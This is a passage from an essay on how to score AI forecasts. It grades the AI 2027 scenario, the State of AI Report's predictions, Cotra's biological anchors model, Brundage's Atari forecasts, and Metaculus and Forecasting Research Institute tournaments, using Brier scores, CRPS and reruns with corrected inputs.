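The biggest miss in August was public concern about AI, which the scenario had predicted would rise much more in surveys than it did. One of the authors commented under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a copy of the August post, that perhaps they should have left this category out, since public attention doesn't speed up or slow down AI development. That is a good reason to leave it out of an estimate of when AI will automate research, but not out of a grade for the scenario, which did make the prediction. Dropping a category after it has gone badly is also selection on the outcome, so a scorer should give the result with and without it.

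Some predictions have no pace to measure. In the scenario, China pulls its AI projects together in mid-2026. The authors wrote in August that this section looked like a miss, but the multiplier doesn't include it. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, covers such claims by giving each of 53 predictions a status. In April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as emerging or not yet testable. Its author described the resulting 51% as in line with the 65% from February, but the 51% is a share of predictions, while the 65% measures pace. Without the 22 undecided predictions, the share would be 87%.

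It is also unclear what multiplier the authors should have expected. Lifland said in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* that the scenario was faster than the authors' median forecasts, though close to what most of them considered the single most likely year. One reason for the gap is that a scenario built from the most likely length of each step leaves out possible delays. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. Such a scenario would last five years, but the project would take nine years on average and has only an 8% chance of finishing in five.

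Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, whereas the scenario has it in March 2027. If everything slowed down equally, his median corresponds to about 37% of the scenario's pace. A measured pace of 65% or 75% is therefore slower than the scenario but faster than he expected. Critics who cite the 65% as proof that he was too excited are mistaken, because he underestimated the pace, at least for the part of the path covered so far.

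That qualification matters because, in the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically in 2027. A commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, the first of which doesn't imply the second. Many people who reject the second story would have accepted most of the first, so a good grade for 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about what comes next.

### The State of AI Report's hit rate

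The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. It publishes every verdict with a reason, which most forecasters don't do. By its own count, the State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

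But the predictions don't include probabilities, so we can't tell whether a 57% hit rate is good. For example, a cautious forecaster might pick events that everybody considers 95% likely, while a bold one might pick events that everybody else considers 5% likely and correctly believe that each has a 30% chance.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score | Brier score of the common view |
|---|---|---|---|
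| Cautious, says 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bold, says 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The hit rate and the Brier score on its own both rank the cautious forecaster above the bold one, even though only the bold one knows something that others don't. You have to compare their forecasts with the common view to see that the bold forecaster is more worth listening to.

The State of AI Report acknowledges this, writing that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". It says that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, and many are. But the hits in the full list in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also include safe predictions: that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's position, that global governance of AI would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, and that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the leader drove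 1.45 million.

Other predictions were scored too early. The 2020 prediction that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm was scored a hit a year later, while regulators were still investigating. The deal did eventually collapse, but nobody could have known that when the prediction was scored. A prediction that local opposition to data centres would sway the November 2026 elections was scored a partial hit before the results were in.

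The grading is also sometimes generous. One prediction graded as a hit was that an image-recognition model would match the record with a tenth of the parameters, but the model credited fell slightly short of the record and had about a fifth of the parameters. Under the State of AI Report's own rules, approaching a threshold without crossing it counts as a partial hit. Another prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, and a later edition broadened this to "acquires or builds". Regrading both as partial hits would lower the strict rate from 48% to 45% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 56%. The lack of probabilities is a much bigger problem than the grading.

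The State of AI Report also breaks its record down by topic, with 75% for industry and 38% for geopolitics. The geopolitics figure comes from four predictions, so changing one verdict could move it by 25 points.

### Which forecasters can be compared

The soundest comparison is between people who gave probabilities for the same questions at about the same time, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. Even then, one question is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. With many questions, the scorer should weight related ones, report a margin of error, and wait until every question is due. Metaculus also advises choosing the scoring method beforehand, because once the results are in, a scorer can usually find a method that supports the answer they prefer.

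Weaker comparisons can still work if one forecaster had the harder task and also did better. *AI 2027* missed the mid-2025 score on SWE-bench by 10.5 points with a lead time of a few months. The median respondent in AI Digest's survey missed the end-of-2025 score by about 7 points with a lead time of nearly a year. The survey did better on that benchmark despite its longer lead time, so adjusting for lead time would not plausibly reverse the order. If the survey had made the larger error, its longer lead time might have been the reason, and the comparison would have been inconclusive.

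Two single-date forecasts of the same event are comparable only if both forecasters meant the same thing by a date. Coulom and Bowling may have meant different things in their forecasts for Go, with one giving a median and the other a latest possible year.

Percentages from different kinds of scoring should never go in one ranking. Kurzweil's 86% is the share of his predictions that he himself judged correct, the State of AI Report's 57% includes half credit, and *AI 2027*'s 75% is the pace of progress relative to its forecast. A scenario running at 75% of its forecast pace could have missed every date in it. To compare these forecasters, someone would have to find events that all of them addressed, work out the probability each forecaster implied for those events by a particular date, and show how much the ranking changes with the assumptions. Coulom's forecast of ten years, for example,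 implied a probability anywhere from 13% to almost zero, depending on the assumptions.

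## Wrong assumptions or a wrong model

A score shows how far off a forecast was but not why. Many AI forecasts combine inputs, such as spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms, with a model that turns those inputs into a date. If the date is wrong, the error may come from the inputs or the model. The difference matters because correcting the inputs can fix the forecast only if the model is sound.

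### Rerunning a forecast with the inputs that occurred

The way to separate the two is to run the model again:

1. Take the model as published, with its original inputs, and check that it reproduces the forecast date, $F$.
2. Replace the inputs with the values that occurred, and change nothing else.
3. Note the new date, $R$, and compare both dates with the true one, $T$.

The total error then splits into a part that comes from the inputs and a part that remains:

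$$T - F = (R - F) + (T - R)$$

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks some ability will need 10,000 times today's effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. The yearly growth in effective compute is the product of three growth rates.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| Computing per dollar | 1.25× | 1.25× |
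| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.25× | 2.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 5.0× |

At a growth rate of $g$, the wait is $\log 10{,}000 / \log g$ years. That gives about 10 years with the forecast rates and 5.7 with the actual ones. Suppose the ability arrives after 4 years. The forecast was 6 years too late, of which wrong inputs explain 4.3 and the model 1.7. (The ability needed only $5^4 = 625$ times the compute, not 10,000.)

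How the 4.3 years divide among the inputs depends on the order in which the scorer corrects them. Correcting algorithmic efficiency removes 3.4 years if it comes first, but only 2.4 if it comes after spending. Comparing logarithms of growth rates avoids this problem, because each input's share is then the same in any order. By that measure, algorithms account for $\log(2.0/1.25)/\log(5.0/2.5)$, or 68%, of the error in growth.

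### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could afford it.

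Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra based several guesses, called "anchors", on biology. Some start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in whether they assume an AI must learn to plan over seconds or years. The most extreme counts all the computation in animals' brains over evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then used forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate the date.

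Cotra's Bio Anchors model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and asked how such good premises had led to a conclusion about twenty years too late. He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI.

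| Input | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | Rapid growth | Close to the forecast |
| Computing per dollar | Steady growth | Close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Added to growth |
| Physical compute (the three above combined) | About 2.8× a year | 3.6× a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× a year | 3.0× a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6× a year | 10.7× a year |

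The 2.8 is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall and physical compute for the rest.

Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 system. The amount halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim at it directly, as they can at a narrow test.

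That adjustment explains less than a third of her error on algorithms, and the rest came from her source. Alexander attributes the source's error to the choice of task. Measured progress varies tenfold with a task's difficulty, he argues, and the 2012 standard was an easy one on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains.

### What the rerun showed

Crox used Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model rather than the original. The extension accounts for AI speeding up its own development and had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's numbers, it gave 2030. Alexander took this as good news for forecasting, since correcting two inputs would have produced a valuable prediction six years early.

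The rerun is weaker evidence than that, because Crox's update also lowered the amount of compute the model required. It did so on the grounds that AI could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Some of the 13-year difference therefore comes from this revised requirement rather than from corrected growth rates. The true arrival date is also still unknown. Alexander compared 2030 with what informed people now expect, and many of them rely on similar extrapolations of compute. The table shows what different arrival dates would imply for Davidson's forecast of 2043.

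| AGI arrives in | Total error | Due to inputs | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15 years too late | 13 years too late | 2 years too late |
| 2030 | 13 years too late | 13 years too late | None |
| 2040 | 3 years too late | 13 years too late | 10 years too early |

Only the column on inputs is known today. If AGI took until 2040, the corrected forecast would be worse than the original.

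A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters in Cotra's model. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. That gap closes around 2042 if growth is 3.6 times a year, and around 2032 if it is 10.7 times. The 2042 date is a decade earlier than Cotra's median, which suggests that her model had growth slow in later decades. Yearly rates alone therefore can't replace rerunning the model.

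Hadshar reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had already rerun Cotra's model with inputs that gave later dates. It kept her compute requirements but replaced some of the other inputs with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2022. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to about 2080. With these inputs the model put the chance by 2070 at about 35%, but when asked directly, the superforecasters put it at 3.8%, under a definition based on economic growth. They evidently didn't believe the model, so a scorer shouldn't credit or blame them for its output.

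### Critics who blame the model

Several people had objected to the report's structure before anyone could check its inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, said the report was overconfident because it gave key inputs single values instead of ranges. This fault in the model probably mattered. On the rough calculation above, algorithms that improved threefold a year would have closed the gap eight or nine years earlier, even if physical compute had grown as forecast. If Cotra had given that rate a 20% chance, the model would have put noticeably more probability on early dates.

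The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the long report depended on just one or two numbers. His main worry was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he also pointed out that little research supported the figure for algorithms. Alexander thought he was wrong about the chips but right about the general danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether because he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replied that no such approach had appeared, though he accepted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050. He also thought the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the plausible ones near the middle. One critic answered that absurd estimates can average out to a sensible number without giving any reason to trust it.

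The same critic thought the shift had come with reasoning models, which do more computation while answering a question. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when these models appeared, as it had in the two years before. A defender of Cotra can call this faster algorithmic progress, and therefore an input error, while a critic can call it a model error because the link between training compute and ability has changed.

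Some evidence supports the critic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before it is trained further by trial and error. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149. The index results come from different test setups, so small gaps mean little. Still, a forecasting model that converts one kind of training into ability at a fixed rate would have missed these gains.

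Alexander's retrospective also prompted a new objection from David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she based this on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of algorithms, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But Cotra also assumed that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, which compounds to 190-fold, or more than two orders of magnitude, over twenty years. Her starting point therefore couldn't reflect the progress that the rest of the model assumed, and correcting the growth rates doesn't fix this.

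Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely fixed the conclusion, and that Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress. Alexander doubted it, because there was essentially one study for her to use. The commenter replied that she did have room to adjust, since she listed about five changes when she shortened her forecast in 2022, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody can test what she would have done, but anyone who reruns a forecast with one input corrected assumes that the forecaster would have left the others alone.

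### Brundage's Atari forecasts for 2017

Conversely, a forecast can come true for reasons that cast doubt on the reasoning behind it. In early 2017, Miles Brundage forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach on a set of about fifty Atari games by the end of the year. On the scoring scale, 0% meant random play and 100% meant the level of a professional game tester. He had plotted past scores and extended the trend by eye.

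Brundage graded his own forecasts in January 2018 with help from Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari-playing AI. Ape-X had reached a median score of 434%, up from about 150% in 2016, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. Rainbow, the best system with resources comparable to those of 2016, reached 223%. Bellemare thought all three forecasts about scores would be false if systems were compared "compute-for-compute".

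| Best score at the end of 2017 | Probability | As written | With compute held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 300–500% | 80% | True | False |
| Median of 400–500% | 60% | True | False |
| Mean of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | False |
| Brier score | | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Only about a quarter of the rise in the median (73 of 284 points) came without a big increase in resources. Extra hardware explains much of the rest, although Ape-X also organised its learning in a new way. Extra hardware also explains part of AlphaGo's jump in strength.

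Brundage was right to mark the forecasts as true, because he had set no limit on compute. He added that readers might otherwise overestimate progress. His overall Brier score was 0.22, or 0.21 without a sub-forecast that he had said he would leave out but included in the published sum. Reversing the three Atari verdicts would raise the score to 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time.

The past scores Brundage extrapolated may have depended on growing compute, so it would be too harsh to conclude that he misjudged the algorithms. If they did, his trend line included some compute growth, and holding compute at its 2016 level would test a forecast he didn't make. A fair rerun would need the amount of compute he expected, which he never stated.

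Another of his forecasts shows how hard it can be to establish the inputs. He gave a 70% chance that some system would match the score of an older one, A3C, with 5% as much data. Bellemare assumed that A3C had used about 320 million frames of play, which meant that Rainbow had needed 7–8% as much data and the forecast was false. After comparing several papers, he concluded that A3C had probably used closer to a billion frames, which made the forecast true for the same Rainbow result.

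### Three ways the split can mislead

Errors in the inputs and the model can cancel, so a correct date doesn't show that either was right. The invented forecaster expected effective compute to grow 2.5-fold a year and thought the ability needed a 10,000-fold increase, which would take 10 years. If growth is really 5-fold a year but the ability needs a ten-million-fold increase, it still arrives after 10 years. Rerunning the model with the true growth rate gives 5.7 years, so correcting the input creates an error of 4.3 years.

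People can also rescue a failed model by choosing convenient inputs, especially when published estimates disagree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale and used it to estimate that algorithms were improving about sixfold a year. That is higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. Here is the rough calculation for Cotra's trillion-fold gap again, with physical compute growing 3.6 times a year.

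| Source of the figure for algorithms | Improvement per year | Gap closes around |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition systems | 1.7× | 2035 |
| The data in Alexander's retrospective | 3.0× | 2032 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2029 |

If transformative AI arrived in any of these years, someone could pick the matching figure and claim the model had been right.

Finally, the true inputs may be unknown. AI companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

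Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he halved his guess at the hardware behind it. To fit the new information, he also had to change his assumptions about the model's size, its arithmetic precision and how fully the chips were used, none of which outsiders can observe. Kaplan also said only "most", so the largest models may have used more.

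An error in estimated compute changes the explanation of progress even when the total is right. Suppose estimates of compute were accurate in 2020 and three times too high by 2026. Physical compute would then have grown by a factor of 3.0 a year instead of 3.6. If the scorer attributes the rest of the growth in effective compute to algorithmic efficiency, the estimated annual growth in efficiency rises from a factor of 3.0 to 3.6. Effective compute grows as before, but algorithms now contribute more than hardware. Alexander had credited the improvement since 2020 to giant data centres, whereas Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Uncertainty about compute is large enough to change which of these explanations the estimates support.

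Better data might not settle the matter, because compute and algorithms may not be separate inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help more as training runs get bigger. In his made-up example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that already used the method would raise its efficiency 3.6-fold just by buying enough chips for the larger run. Multiplying a growth rate for compute by one for algorithms, as Cotra's model does, treats that gain as if it would have happened without the extra chips.

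### When wrong inputs are a fair defence

"The model was right but the inputs were wrong" is a fair defence if the forecaster stated the inputs in advance and somebody specified how to rerun the model with corrected inputs before seeing the result. Otherwise, the forecaster could invent an assumption afterwards and blame it, or a scorer could try several reruns and report only the one that matches what happened.

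Cotra (2020) meets the first condition unusually well. She released the model in *Draft report on AI timelines* as a program in which readers could compare other people's forecasts for various inputs. She also said which input she trusted least, and that was the one that failed. She doesn't fully meet the second condition, because nobody had agreed in 2020 which data would replace her inputs or whether the compute requirement could change too. However, Crox did his rerun before AGI arrived, so the date of 2030 is a real prediction that can still fail. Brundage can't use the defence in either direction, because he stated no assumption about compute.

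A forecaster can meet both conditions by publishing a short note with the forecast. The note should name the source that will supply each input, list the parts of the model that must stay fixed, and set a limit, such as three years, beyond which a remaining error counts against the model. The forecaster should also keep a copy of the program, because a published graph may not match it, as happened with *AI 2027*.

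Even a fair defence of the model doesn't change the original score. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, Cotra's 8% earns a squared error of 0.85 whether the assumptions or the model were wrong, and anyone who planned around the 2050s was still misled. The defence is relevant to whether to use the model again. Anyone who does will need new guesses about spending, chips and algorithms, and Cotra's errors on these inputs nearly all made the forecast date later.

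## What the systematic records show

Cotra's error about algorithms is one case, so it can't show whether forecasters usually err in the same direction. Collections of scored forecasts are better evidence, but they give conflicting results about the direction, often because of which questions could have been resolved by the time of scoring.

### Predicted dates for human-level AI

Before he had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions, Armstrong made an early attempt to study AI forecasts systematically with Kaj Sotala in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 published statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

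Armstrong and Sotala could use the data to test whether people favour dates far enough off to be safe and near enough to be interesting. They could also test the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, for which they found no support. But the data revealed almost nothing about accuracy. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was necessarily too early, while predictions for later dates, such as 2040, couldn't yet be scored. Counting only settled predictions would have given a 100% failure rate, all from excessive optimism, even if every remaining prediction later proved correct.

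The paper also reported that experts' predicted dates looked no different from amateurs'. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

### Every resolved AI question on Metaculus

In 2023, Metaculus scored all the resolved questions in its four AI categories: 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date. Scoring whole categories prevents anyone from picking out the questions with embarrassing forecasts, but it still leaves out questions that hadn't resolved.

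A number needs a different score from a yes-or-no answer. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of $x$ or less, and $o$ is the actual result. The term $\mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}$ is 1 if the result was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in effect the average Brier score for the question "will the result be at most $x$?" over every possible $x$.

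Metaculus tested two versions of the crowd's forecast. The Community Prediction is a median that accounts for when people forecast. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then pushes the result towards the extremes to correct for excessive caution.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
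| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baselines, 50% for yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the permitted range for the rest, are easy to beat. Metaculus didn't report how many of the 64 events happened. If 18 or fewer did, or 46 or more, then forecasting the actual rate for every event would have matched or beaten the Community Prediction.

The numerical baseline has another weakness: it depends on how wide a range the question writer allowed. If every range had been twice as wide, with the same centre, the community's CRPS would have halved to 0.048 without any better forecasting, while the baseline's would have fallen only to about 0.11. A baseline of "no change" or "the trend continues" would have been a harder test for both kinds of question.

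Metaculus published its analysis to answer a critic who had scored a smaller set of questions, found a Brier score of 0.237 and called the result "near chance". Metaculus got 0.207 because it used a different sample. It also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, and the simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 is therefore compatible with either good calibration on hard questions or moderate miscalibration, and 64 questions are too few to distinguish the two very well.

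Pushing forecasts towards the extremes helped on yes-or-no questions and hurt slightly on numerical ones. In the comments, Metaculus explained that the community had already been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, so pushing those forecasts further made them worse.

One reader pointed out that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in scoring itself, and asked for the data. Metaculus referred the reader to its public interface but hadn't released the code. The bigger limitation for anyone interested in capabilities is that the AI categories also cover funding, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields. A crowd could predict those well without knowing much about what models will be able to do.

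### Benchmarks against everything else

Open Philanthropy looked at the direction of the errors as well as their size. It commissioned 111 questions in 2019 for a Metaculus tournament with prize money, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

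To see whether the crowd's forecasts were too high or too low, Open Philanthropy's analyst found where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If the crowd is calibrated, a tenth of results fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. Too many results near the top mean the forecasts were too low.

Across all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly and showed no sign of bias. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could be chance. The pooled results showed no bias because opposite errors cancelled, as they did in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

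Being too optimistic about hardware measures or paper counts isn't the same as being too optimistic about AI's usefulness. The analyst suggested that AI does better on tests than in the world, but also gave good reasons to doubt that reading. One hardware measure was the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of which had no graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in a field.

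The crowd beat an even spread on about 70% of the questions, but its average log score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. An even spread scores zero, and higher is better. In an earlier and less public Metaculus series, a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions and showed no bias. The questions differed, so the higher score doesn't prove that these forecasters were better.

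Open Philanthropy also mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Someone judging the forecasts at that point might have concluded that they were too optimistic about the pace of progress.

*The knowability of the future* reports that market prices on about a million resolved contracts, across twelve subject areas, matched how often the events happened. Good calibration overall doesn't rule out a bias on AI benchmarks, because opposite errors can cancel out within a broad subject area, as they did in Open Philanthropy's pooled result.

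In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to forecast scores on four benchmarks. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he compared the first set of forecasts with the best scores at the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
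| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH forecast is one of the most quoted misses in the field. It was a bad miss, but also very sensitive to the deadline. Google posted the paper on Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 29 June, one day before the forecast fell due. The best score published before that was 6.9%. If Google had waited two days, the same forecast would have been scored as too optimistic. Open Philanthropy's analyst had looked for this kind of accident of timing among the tournament's biggest misses and found none.

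Even with the delay, a forecaster who thought a score of 50% was years away would still have been wrong about the state of the field. But the record covers only four benchmarks and one deadline, so the timing of a single paper determines much of it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, is the usual source for the claim that even the best forecasters underestimate AI. Its 169 participants worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write persuasive reasons. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

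The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Somebody had to derive these probabilities from forecast distributions, because the Olympiad question asked for a year and the benchmark questions asked for a score, rather than a yes or no. The institute's summary doesn't describe the conversion. The figures presumably give the chance of a result *at least* that good, since the exact score that occurred would have had a probability near zero.

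A scorer can interpolate between two points of a forecast, as with the 2016 survey, but not beyond the last one. If the highest score a forecaster mentioned was 85%, with a 5% chance of passing it, and the result was 90%, the forecast shows only that the forecaster's probability of a result that high was at most 5%. The scorer's assumption about the shape of the forecast beyond its last point therefore matters most for the most surprising results.

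The experts' average of 24.6% should be compared with 50%, not 100%. A calibrated forecaster's results fall above the middle of the forecast half the time and below it half the time, so these probabilities should average about 50%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and the superforecasters' 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. But the questions were far from independent, since better language models raise all of these scores. If they were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in four and one in ten. The superforecasters' result is hard to attribute to bad luck, but the experts' result is much less clear.

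The choice of questions matters too. The institute's summary says that the 38 included "AI benchmarks and other AI progress indicators", but doesn't give their number or explain why it discusses these four. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes at least one more near-term AI question, about spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Nothing suggests that the institute hid contrary results, but selective reporting would lower the average. If there were eight independent AI questions and someone reported only the four where AI had most exceeded expectations, a calibrated group would average 28% on those four. The experts' 24.6% would then be ordinary. The superforecasters' 9.7% would still be unusual, because a calibrated group would have a less than 7% chance of averaging that low.

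The Olympiad question introduces selection bias. It was about when an AI would win gold, so it could be resolved by 2025 only if an AI had won by then. If progress had been slower than expected, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have counted it as an overestimate. Without this question, the averages rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions when the experts were judged on questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

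Two climate questions suggest why the experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect knowledge of AI, or a general optimism about one's own field that happened to be right. Hadshar lists only about 30 AI experts in the tournament, so the group was also small.

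Individual participants forecast less accurately than the simple baselines, but the median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" baseline, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

A good example of extrapolation comes from the institute's own paper *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which compared AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best model's Brier score was 0.101 and the superforecasters' was 0.081, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Linear extrapolation predicted that they would draw level in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In mid-2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had drawn level, a few months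 before the central date and well within the interval.

Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so neither the worried nor the unworried can cite the tournament as evidence that they forecast better.

### Early results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. It covers far more AI experts than the XPT did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP began in mid-2025 and its forecasts for the end of 2026 don't resolve until 31 December, so it has only early readings on capabilities, three of which stand out.

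| Forecast by the median expert | Made | Early reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | August–September 2025 | Happened in September 2026 |
| Best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

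The first forecast, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance by 2040 to an event that has since happened. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The forecast's squared error is 0.16, which is respectable, but the solution came surprisingly early. If the risk was equal in every year to 2040, the forecast implied about a 6% chance of success within the first year. The question also counts substantial help, which avoids an argument about credit.

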